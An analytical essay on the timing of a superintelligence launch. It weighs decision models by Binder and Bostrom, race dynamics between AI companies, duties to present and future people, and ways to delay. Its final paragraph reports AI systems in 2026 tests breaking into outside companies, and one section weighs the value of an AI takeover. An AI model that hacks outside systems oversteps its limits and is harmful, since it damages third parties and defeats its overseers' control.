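S = e^(−ht) × (1 − r), where r = r₀ × e^(−λt)

and r₀ is the risk of a launch today. (Risk falls continuously in this version, so a λ of 10% removes about 9.5% of it over a full year.)

Waiting a little longer raises the launch's chance of success at a rate of λr a year. It also exposes the world to other catastrophes at a rate of h, but these change the result only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − r. Waiting therefore pays while λr is greater than h(1 − r), or

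λr/(1 − r) > h.

The left side shrinks as r falls. The two sides are equal, and the government should launch, when

r = h/(h + λ).

McAleese's simpler rule favours delay if a year of research lowers the risk from AI by more than that year adds in other risks. It leaves out the factor 1 − r, so it understates the case for waiting when the launch will probably fail. If r is 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, McAleese would stop waiting once h exceeded about 1%, whereas the limit on Binder's reasoning is 2%.

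The difference is largest in the doom scenario. When r is 90%, a launch is nine times as likely to fail as to succeed, so waiting is worthwhile if λ is above h/9. If h is 0.1% a year, a year of research needs to lower the risk only from 90% to 89.99%, though progress that slow would justify only a short wait. When r is 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if λ is above 9h, or 0.9% a year.

The starting risk, r₀, doesn't appear in the formula for when to launch. A pessimist and an optimist who agree about h and λ should therefore launch at the same level of risk, though the pessimist expects to take longer to reach it.

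### How long the wait would be

The time needed to reach the launch point is

t = (1/λ) × ln(r₀ ÷ r at launch).

Binder calculated the launch risk for λ = 10%. The waiting times, survival chances and rows for slower progress are additional calculations from the same formulas.

| λ | h | Launch when r is | Wait from 50% | Chance of survival | Wait from 90% | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
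| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% | 45 years | 95% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% | 23 years | 72% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 118 years | 85% | 147 years | 82% |
| 2% | 1% | 33% | 20 years | 54% | 50 years | 41% |

An immediate launch gives a 50% chance of survival in the first case and 10% in the second. Waiting improves both chances in every row, but the second improves far more. In the last row, waiting 20 years adds only four percentage points in the first case, while waiting 50 years adds 31 in the second.

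An h of 0.1% is close to the figure based on Ord's estimates, and 1% is higher than almost any published estimate. McAleese's guess starts at a λ of 2%. No measurement supports either value of λ, so a government can't use the table to choose a year.

The model suggests that ten years is a short delay. With a starting risk of 60%, a λ of 10% and an h of 0.1%, the best wait is 41 years, which would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 95%. Waiting ten years would raise it to 77%, about two-thirds of the possible gain. After those ten years, the gain in survival chance from waiting another year would still be about 28 times the loss.

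Launching too early is also a worse mistake than launching too late. In the table's first row, which starts from 50%, launching 20 years before the best date lowers the chance of survival by about four percentage points, while launching 20 years after it lowers the chance by about one.

Slower safety progress lengthens the wait only up to a point. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and h is 0.1%, the longest wait is about 230 years, which occurs when λ is roughly 0.3%. If λ is 0.1% or less, the government should launch at once, because research doesn't reduce the risk from AI fast enough to offset the other dangers of waiting. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with much shorter waits, in a formula that uses ordinary mortality instead of h.

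### Slow or uneven safety progress

If λ is zero, Binder's rule is to launch immediately, even at a 90% risk, because a 10% chance of survival today is better than the same chance after years of exposure to other catastrophes. This conclusion depends on ignoring the years people would live before the launch, which were the whole benefit of delay in the earlier case of constant risk.

Some safety progress may not be enough to justify waiting either, if AI is already dangerous before the launch. In Binder's model, an unused superintelligence harms nobody. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a takeoff in which all the danger comes from AI systems in use and, for a given level of safety knowledge, does not depend on how capable those systems are. Safety research reduces this danger only as time passes, so a slower takeoff makes no given month safer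 and adds months of exposure at the end.

If λ falls over time, the government should accept a higher risk at launch. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's stages, r had fallen from 60% to 16% by the time progress became very slow. With h at 0.1%, further waiting is worthwhile only if λ is still above about 0.5%. If λ has permanently dropped below that, the government should launch at 16%, although a constant λ of 10% would have justified waiting until r reached 1%.

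Following the break-even rule can mean launching too early during a temporary lull in safety progress, because the rule compares launching now only with launching a moment later. Suppose the risk r stays at 30% for five years, until researchers get access to the finished system and quickly halve the risk. During the lull, λ is zero, so the rule favors launching, with a 70% chance of survival. Waiting for the breakthrough raises that chance to about 85%.

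McAleese's straight line gives a different stopping point. Because the proportion of the remaining risk removed each year keeps rising, waiting improves the chance of survival until the risk reaches zero after 50 years, as long as h stays below 1%. With h at 0.1%, launching then gives a 95% chance of survival, the same as in the table's first row, although the launch comes 11 years later.

### Changing dangers and uncertain risks

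A higher h raises the acceptable launch risk, r. When h is much smaller than λ, doubling h roughly doubles the acceptable r. It also makes the launch earlier by the time research takes to halve the risk, which is about seven years when λ is 10%.

However, a forecast that h will rise is no reason to launch before it does. A government that can launch at short notice should use the safer years for research and reconsider when h rises. If a launch takes years to prepare, the government needs to start preparing earlier.

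A brief crisis is a poor reason to launch. Suppose r is 20%, λ is 10%, and a threat of war raises h to 3% for two years before it returns to 0.1%. The break-even rule favours launching during the crisis, which gives an 80% chance of survival. But if the government waits through the crisis and beyond, until r falls to 1%, the chance is about 91%. The two dangerous years add less risk than the extra safety research removes.

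The government may also be unsure of r. If it can't learn more, it can use its average estimate of r. With λ at 10% and h at 0.1%, a system that is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 90% risk calls for the same 39-year wait as one known to carry a 50% risk.

Testing can change the best wait considerably. Suppose a system with risk r fails a safety test with probability r, as Bostrom assumes. If the system in this example passes one test, the average risk estimate falls to 18% and the best wait falls to 29 years. If it fails, the estimate rises to 82% and the best wait rises to 44 years. These figures don't account for later tests, which could change the plan again.

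Bostrom's own calculation allows for repeated tests. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. A new test follows each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk. The best plan is then a policy that sets the launch date based on the test results, launching a system early if it keeps passing and delaying it if it keeps failing.

These tests are good at identifying extremely dangerous systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom also treats each result as new evidence in his calculation. If all the tests share a blind spot, as Bowkis and colleagues fear could happen with automated research, a long run of passes would justify much less confidence.

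### If AI never becomes safe enough

Safety research might fail altogether. Suppose r starts at 50% and λ is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If the government can't tell which, the average risk cannot fall below 25%. With h at 0.1%, the best plan is to wait about 35 years and launch at an average risk of about 26%, which gives a 72% chance of survival.

In practice, the government would probably notice if decades of research had achieved nothing. Under Binder's rule, it should then launch despite the 50% risk, because a constant h makes extinction certain eventually and any chance of a safe launch is better than none. Binder also derives a maximum wait that holds however quickly the risk falls. With a starting risk of 50% and h at 0.1%, it is about 690 years, because by then the other dangers alone would have reduced the chance of survival to 50%.

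This is the least convincing part of the model. An h of 0.1% gives humanity 1,000 years on average, which is a long time to find another way to become safe. People might also reduce h without superintelligence. If h started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering one of these catastrophes. Someone who counted that as success would prefer never launching to launching now unless r was below about 10%.

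In Bostrom's model, life without superintelligence has value, so never launching is the best choice when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes little or no progress. Binder's model can't produce that result because only a safe launch counts as success.

The opposite mistake is to keep postponing the launch after r has fallen far enough. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. It could also happen without anyone being irrational, because each new group of people in charge may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

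Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries that it could happen if a single dominant power or an international body controls the date. In the table's first row, an extra 500 years would cut the chance of survival from 95% to about 58%.

### Why frightened governments launch sooner

A government usually cares more about its own country than about humanity as a whole. A nuclear war could destroy the country but leave enough survivors elsewhere for civilisation to recover. The value of h may therefore be 0.1% for humanity but 1% for the government.

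With a λ of 10%, the government would launch at a risk of 9%, although 1% would be best for humanity. If the risk started at 50%, the government would launch 22 years too soon, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 95% to 89%. A ruler who thought he had a 5% chance of being overthrown each year, and feared that as much as death, would launch at a risk of 33% if he expected superintelligence to keep him in power.

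Binder warns that sharing a safety technique could then increase the total risk. The technique might lower r enough for a frightened government to launch, but not enough to make launching wise for humanity.

Sharing a technique does harm, however, only if the government would otherwise have launched later and at a lower risk. If it would soon launch at a 9% risk anyway, a technique that lets it launch today at 8% makes everyone safer.

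A temporary crisis could have that effect. Suppose r is 12%, and the government's h is 1% for two years and 0.1% afterwards. Without new help, r is still 9.8% when the crisis ends, just above the level at which the government would have launched during it. The government then waits until r reaches 1%, and humanity's chance of survival is about 97%, assuming humanity's h is 0.1% throughout. If, during the crisis, somebody shares a technique that cuts r by 30%, to 8.4%, the government launches immediately and the chance of survival is about 92%. The same technique would have helped if shared two years later.

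Safety improvements can also tempt governments to use a more dangerous version of a technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can each wait, use a version they understand well, or use a more powerful one they understand less. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race but raises the risk of a shared disaster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state chooses the cautious version, which carries a 2% risk, over the powerful one, which carries a 10% risk. If a shared discovery halves the risk of the powerful version, the state may switch to it and raise the risk from 2% to 5%. If the discovery cuts the powerful version's risk to 1%, switching makes everyone safer.

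The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the dangerous version. Stafford and colleagues find that safety discoveries are more likely to reduce the total risk in that case. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a tool for exploring the trade-off between safety and performance, similarly predicts a weaker effect when companies are already close to the limit of what they can build. Neither result is a reason to keep every safety technique secret. A method that makes the most capable systems much safer is a better candidate for sharing than one that only slightly reduces the danger of a reckless launch.

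### When rivals can launch first

A government or company that wants to wait must also consider what its rivals will do. Suppose two companies each have a superintelligence with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each expects the other to launch tomorrow. A company that waits still faces the 30% risk and gives up the prize for being first. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, both choices would become worse by the same amount, and the company would still launch.

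*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this cancellation. In the model, rivals launch even when the expected result is worse than not launching, and they do so under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophe is larger. Each company counts the harm to itself but ignores the equal harm to its rival, so it launches too soon even if it takes its own destruction seriously.

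Tan's result depends on the rival launching anyway. If one company's waiting leads the other to wait too, waiting reduces the risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, and can pause and restart at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate that they can't change. Once the more advanced company goes beyond what is safe, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

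If the continuing risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can settle into moving only as fast as safety allows. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A low continuing risk can therefore be more dangerous in the end, because companies that never slow down remain exposed to it until disaster strikes.

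This gives some hope in the doom scenario, but only if the companies believe they are in it. If the true risk is 60% but their executives think it is 2%, they may race anyway. In this model, faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain, though it doesn't rule out racing.

Companies must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that can't restart once they stop. Each keeps going as long as the percentage increase in its future profits from further development exceeds the added chance of disaster. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

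Faster detection can make matters worse, because each company may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find this problem when companies have only moderate trust in each other's rationality. With even faster detection, stopping first becomes safe enough to be worthwhile again.

Gan's calculation suggests that the prize for winning could matter more than each company's indifference to the danger it poses to the others. In the calculation, three competing companies go through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the pace that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Removing the competition for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap, even if each company still ignored the danger it posed to the others.

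But Gan assumed the racing speed, then set the companies' desire to win high enough that they would choose it. Competition plays a smaller role in the same calculation if the danger at full speed is 25%, or if Gan removes the companies' disregard for one another first. The calculation shows how competition could cause most of the haste, but it doesn't measure how strongly real companies want to win.

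Executives' public statements are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's account than to Tan's. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man offered to stop first.

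## Present people and future generations

In the earlier example with a 60% risk, the best wait in Binder's model is about 40 years. Most people over 50 today would die of ordinary causes before it ended. Someone who cares only about people already alive would want a much earlier launch.

### When future people count

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for patience in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter who enjoys it, should put preventing extinction ahead of hurrying. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, they might support far more people than Earth can, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But those lives are only a small part of the future, and extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom later wrote that even very long delays can be best on this impersonal view if they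 lower existential risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the settled future would end a billion years from now, regardless of when it began. Starting a year late loses at most a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, which is worth at least ten million years of delay. A ten-year delay would make up for the lost time if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Reflective altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* questions Bostrom's later, similar estimate that a reduction of that size would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives.

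The impersonal view still doesn't favour waiting forever, because another catastrophe could end humanity first. If the yearly chance of that, h, is 0.1%, each year of waiting reduces the expected value of the future by a thousandth, which in this illustration is a million times the value of the year itself. This leads back to Binder's rule, which balances h against safety progress. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

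The enormous figures also depend on humanity lasting a long time after the launch. If it faced a 20% risk of extinction every century forever, its future would last about 450 years on average. People now alive have about 40 years left each, so extinction would then destroy about eleven times as much life as they alone would lose. A loss of that size is a strong reason for care, though not an astronomically large one.

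*Summary*, a digest of a paper by David Thorstad, describes when a "time of perils" would make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. The dangerous period would have to last less than 50 centuries, the risk would then have to stay below 1% a century, and each century would have to be better than the last. Some argue that this will happen as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power, but Thorstad isn't convinced. People who want to build advanced AI quickly often assume that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers. If they are right, a failed launch would destroy a very long future, so their assumption is also a reason to be careful.

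### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing sets the impersonal view aside. It compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. A person who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, he argues, whereas everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. A heart patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime, and ordinary deaths are likewise the main harm from delaying superintelligence.

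His basic timing model keeps the death rates of his go/no-go model, an m0 of 2.5% a year before the launch and an m1 of about 0.07% after it, but the risk r now falls at the rate λ while everyone waits. Another year of waiting makes the launch more likely to succeed, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance, and the launch should go ahead, when

r = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ).

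(Bostrom's risk falls by a fixed share each year. A 10% yearly fall is a continuous λ of about 10.5%.)

This is almost Binder's formula, r = h/(h + λ), with ordinary deaths in place of existential catastrophes. The rate of ordinary deaths is 25 times an h of 0.1%, so the acceptable risk is much higher. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19% in Bostrom's model and about 1% in Binder's. Starting from 60%, the best wait is about 11 years for existing people and about 40 for humanity's survival.

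The government's proposed ten-year delay is therefore close to the best choice even if future generations don't count. With the actual death rate of just under 0.8%, the formula gives an optimal wait of about 21 years. The true optimal wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate will rise as people age.

### Very fast and very slow safety progress

The table shows the best waiting times in Bostrom's basic model, which counts every year of life equally. The second column, calculated from the formula above, shows the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

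| Yearly fall in r | Launch when r is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves little because a 50% risk falls by half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people die. If it removes 90% a year, it makes sense to wait until the risk is only 1%, but that takes less than two years.

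The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula always gives a wait of less than ten years. For 60%, the longest wait is about 12 years. Only very high starting risks justify waiting for decades.

These waits are for a known risk, but Bostrom also calculates waits when the risk is unknown at first and the system undergoes repeated safety tests. In one case, safety progress is rapid for about 15 months, then slows to 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true risk is 1% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Overall, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

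If progress in the five-year stage is 10% instead, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still gain overall, because tests allow safer systems to be launched sooner than dangerous ones. Better testing can therefore lead to an earlier launch, even when it is used cautiously.

### How people value extra years

So far, the analysis has counted every year of life equally, regardless of when it comes or how good it is. Bostrom drops these assumptions one at a time.

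| Assumptions | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% discount, life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
| 3% discount, life after launch ten times as good | 4.1 years | 8.6 years | 2.6 months |
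| 3% discount, life twice as good, each extra year worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting future years reduces the value of living for centuries but hardly affects the value of the next decade. Its effect is small if safety improves quickly and enormous if safety improves slowly. At the model's death rate, only about 15% of people now alive would survive a 76-year wait, so for most of them it would be the same as never launching advanced AI.

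The prospect of a better life after the launch favors launching sooner, since people live worse than they could while they wait. But this effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to benefit. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, no improvement in the quality of life justifies launching while the risk is above about 34%.

If life is better after advanced AI arrives, discounting can also shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. With life twice as good, moving from Bostrom's lowest discount rate to his highest shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. For an 80% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same change lengthens the wait from about 22 to 31 years.

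The table's last row represents people who would refuse a coin flip between dying and doubling their remaining years. They wait only a little longer. In the slow case they launch after almost 32 years, at a 58% risk of universal death. A model in which cautious people accept those odds probably leaves out something they care about.

### Priority for the worse off

An average over everyone alive also hides the conflict between old and young people over the launch date. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits to the badly off, should therefore usually want an earlier date.

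Bostrom argues that poor countries' younger populations don't give them a reason to favour later launch dates, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. His argument assumes that the treatments would reach them. If rich countries got the cures decades earlier, the world's poorest people would bear the full risk of the launch and might die before they benefited. The claim that they have less to lose is also a judgment about how good their lives are, and many of them might reject it.

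The argument also depends on who counts as badly off. If having few years left makes someone badly off, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The young then have a strong claim to reach 70, and a risky launch threatens their chance of doing so, so the best launch date is much later.

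Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because old age now often comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health during the rest of it. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how their claims compare with a child's.

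Out of concern for family, grandparents may accept delaying advanced AI for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want it sooner for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Some readers objected that the paper treats superintelligence as the only way to avoid ageing. A 30-year-old has much less reason to accept a dangerous launch if ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, might produce comparable treatments for ageing within a few decades.

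The paper models how death rates before launch affect the best delay. In one scenario, the best delay for a finished system with an 80% risk of catastrophe is 6.3 years. If death rates fell to the level expected after launch as soon as the system was finished, the best delay would be 18 years, or about 34 with a lower discount rate. If death rates doubled, perhaps because AI had made the world more dangerous, it would be 2.6 years.

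The prospect of anti-ageing treatments could be enough to justify a longer delay. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years would today, and it might be worth waiting until the risk from AI was tiny.

The paper doesn't give a probability for such a breakthrough, so its main tables effectively assume there won't be one. Bostrom does say a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. A smaller improvement would also lengthen the best wait. In the basic model, halving the death rate extends it from 11 to 17 years for a 60% risk that falls by 10% a year. The objection therefore shows that the published waits are probably too short for young people, but not by how much.

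### Objections to counting only existing people

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, which would let him promote the bold claim that the world should hurry and, when attacked, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from one set of assumptions. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

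Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share influence over a decision, and that it is worth working out what each theory implies. That approach is reasonable, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in the paper without reminding readers that this depends on whose interests count, so Haggstrom has some grounds for his complaint.

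Other critics say the paper misdescribes what existing people want. In the online discussion of the paper, readers credited Jan Kulveit with the point that ordinary people want long and pleasant lives, but also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone can care only about existing people and still give weight to humanity's survival, because existing people care about it.

How much present people care about future generations is disputed. Governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over periods longer than their voters will live, but they spend far more on current needs and leave large debts behind. One participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the most straightforward way didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad. This suggests that most people's concern isn't overwhelming, though it may still be substantial.

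Substantial concern for humanity's survival would be enough to delay the best launch date. If each person values that survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, the best wait rises from about 11 to 18 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 9%. These figures combine Bostrom's basic model with Binder's and use the same 60% starting risk, falling by 10% a year.

Another objection is that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on any fair chance of a very long life. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, a 5% chance of 1,400 years is better than 40 years for certain. A medieval king who took that gamble would probably have prevented everyone now alive from existing. Most of us are glad that nobody had the choice, and people born after a cautious launch may be glad that we were careful.

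### Whether AI successors would count

A critic within the effective altruism movement argues that the impersonal case for delay isn't really utilitarian. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without any civilisation, but an AI that took over might build its own, perhaps across many star systems, and its members might have experiences and preferences that matter. A utilitarian who gives no special weight to the human species can't assume that such a future would be worthless.

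On this argument, the harm that clearly remains is to people alive at the time. They also have much to gain from better medicine, so the critic thinks they should favour speed if the risk is low, for example below 15%. He accepts that delay makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is likely, and that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious or that a takeover would cause great suffering. But he complains that people rarely make those arguments in detail.

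The critic's opponents reply that he has no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Nobody knows whether AI systems in such a civilisation would be conscious. Even if they were, they might care about nothing that people value, whereas each human generation shares a great deal with the next. The critic answers that, given the same uncertainty, an AI civilisation could also be better than ours.

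The calculation supports his opponents unless the two futures are almost equal in expected value. If an AI civilisation would be worth 99% as much as a human one, preventing a takeover would save only 1% of the future's value. But in the earlier illustration with a billion years at stake, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth at least 100,000 years of delay. A strict utilitarian would stop caring about takeover only if she thought that AI successors would on average do at least as well as humans. That is possible, but it is a bold assumption to rely on when launching a system nobody understands.

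Many supporters of delay would readily admit that they care about humanity for its own sake. The critic's argument shows that they need to defend that preference directly, because the size of the future alone doesn't justify it, but it doesn't refute them.

### Income and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk is worth accepting for economic growth. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but might destroy humanity in any year. According to Bostrom, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the planner tolerates far more risk if the AI also makes people live longer.

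A simplified version with invented figures shows why. The AI raises income by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. At today's income, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. The planner keeps the AI running until another year of growth is no longer worth a 1% risk of extinction.

If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to her well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total risk of 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. In the second case, even unlimited income wouldn't justify a one-off risk above about 14%, because income can add only a limited amount to a person's well-being, and she has to be alive to benefit.

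Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, because each one brings a full year of experience. With the faster decline in the value of income, four and a half years of growth would justify a one-off risk of at most 6%. If the AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, the limit would rise to about 53%. Wealth alone is therefore a poor reason to launch a superintelligence in the doom scenario, and nearly all of the selfish case for an early launch depends on its medical benefits.

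### How much safety a year must buy

Each of these views implies a minimum fall in transition risk that makes another year of delay worthwhile. The table gives this minimum in percentage points, calculated from the formulas of Bostrom and Binder.

| Who or what counts | If r is now 60% | If r is now 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Existing people, at the actual death rate of just under 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
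| Humanity's survival, with h at 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A year of delay has to achieve more to be worthwhile when the risk is low, because a launch would probably succeed without the delay, and waiting would make its benefits come a year later.

One participant in online debates about AI safety would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year's delay, all things considered. The participant assumed that at least the United States was already acting strongly against the danger, so the main worry was an outside shock, with a chance of roughly 1% a year, that might leave AI in less careful hands. Without such shocks, the participant's figure fell to about 0.002.

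Another participant thought 0.1 was far too high for society as a whole and guessed that people would endorse something closer to 0.01. He would be very surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. Someone replied that governments already seem to tolerate large nuclear risks that they could reduce with some sacrifice. But governments may tolerate a danger they inherited more readily than one they would have to choose, so their record on nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how much extinction risk they would accept to get advanced AI sooner.

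In a separate debate about a pause, two people who disagreed about its merits both accepted that, for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, a year of delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. They reached this figure by comparing the risk removed with the share of the world's population that dies each year. One of them still favoured delay because he expected each year to remove notably more risk than that.

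McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At a 60% risk, that would justify another year of delay at every rate in the table, though only just at Bostrom's death rate. At a 20% risk, it is too little to justify the delay for existing people at that death rate, but still more than enough for humanity's survival. People who disagree about future generations could therefore support the same delay at first and disagree only about when to end it.

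## How the means of delay change its effect

The calculations so far give a year of delay the same value however it comes about. In practice, how people cause a delay affects who builds superintelligence, what they can learn beforehand and how suddenly it arrives. If chips improve slowly, the same few companies advance at a slower pace and safety researchers can study each new model. If one careful company stops for ten years, its rivals carry on, and the world may get no delay.

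### Five ways to slow down

The table gives the likely effects of each method on the competition and on safety research.

| Means of delay | Number of competitors | Leader's margin | Secrecy | Researchers' access to advanced systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower hardware progress | Stays small | Little change | Little change | Continues, with slower improvement |
| One company's pause | Grows at the front as rivals catch up | Shrinks | Little change | Good inside that company |
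| National rule | Falls at home, may grow abroad | The country's lead shrinks | Grows if the military is exempt | Depends on whether training stops |
| International agreement | Falls, apart from secret projects | Frozen if everyone complies | Cheats have most to gain from it | Limited to existing models if training stops |
| Pause between capability and launch | Grows as rivals finish their own systems | Shrinks | High, since the finished system is worth stealing | Best, for those the company lets in |

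Slowing hardware progress disrupts competition between AI developers the least. The most advanced systems stay expensive, so only a few large companies can build them, and inspectors can monitor those more easily than hundreds of small ones. McAleese likes the idea for this reason but thinks it would be hard to carry out, because chipmakers have strong incentives to keep improving their products. He thinks it is more feasible for suppliers to refuse large amounts of computing power to customers who show no commitment to safety.

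Governments can also slow AI with measures they adopt for other reasons. Bostrom mentions chip export controls, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Export controls are unusual because they slow only one side. If they set Chinese developers back by six months, American companies could spend those six months on safety without losing the lead, though they could also keep racing.

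A company that pauses alone uses up its lead over competitors. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the leads are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

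Even a few months could be valuable at the right moment. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's stages, a new system carries a 46% risk when its developers finish it and 31% after three months of testing. Suppose the leader waits those three months, and a careless rival that overtakes it would launch a system with a 55% risk. Waiting still lowers the overall risk unless the rival has more than about a 62% chance of overtaking the leader.

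A national rule solves part of this problem, because no company in the country loses ground to a domestic rival by waiting. But the country uses up its lead over other countries. Bostrom worries that an exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the armed forces. He thinks this could bring less openness, more emphasis on destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety research. He also fears that a national ban could stay in place too long, though he considers this less likely if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI.

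A government could allow development to continue whenever a system meets a safety standard, instead of banning it. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory but doubts anyone can write the standard precisely enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power, but nobody can yet measure how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe.

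An international agreement would keep the signatories' relative positions roughly the same if they all complied. It would also create the largest reward for cheating, because a secret project would have no open competitors. Bostrom describes a modest version in which the United States and China are equally advanced in AI, and both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This would produce a shorter delay than a general ban, but each side would risk less by trusting the other.

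Such a ban on training would leave safety researchers with only the models that already exist, and how much this matters depends on when the ban begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks present models offer almost endless material to study, so researchers could now make good use of a long halt.

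Pausing after a system becomes capable but before it is launched lets researchers study the real system, which is why the earlier comparison of early and late delay favoured this kind of pause. But the system may cause harm during the pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which AI systems broke into outside organisations, some during safety tests. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it access to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

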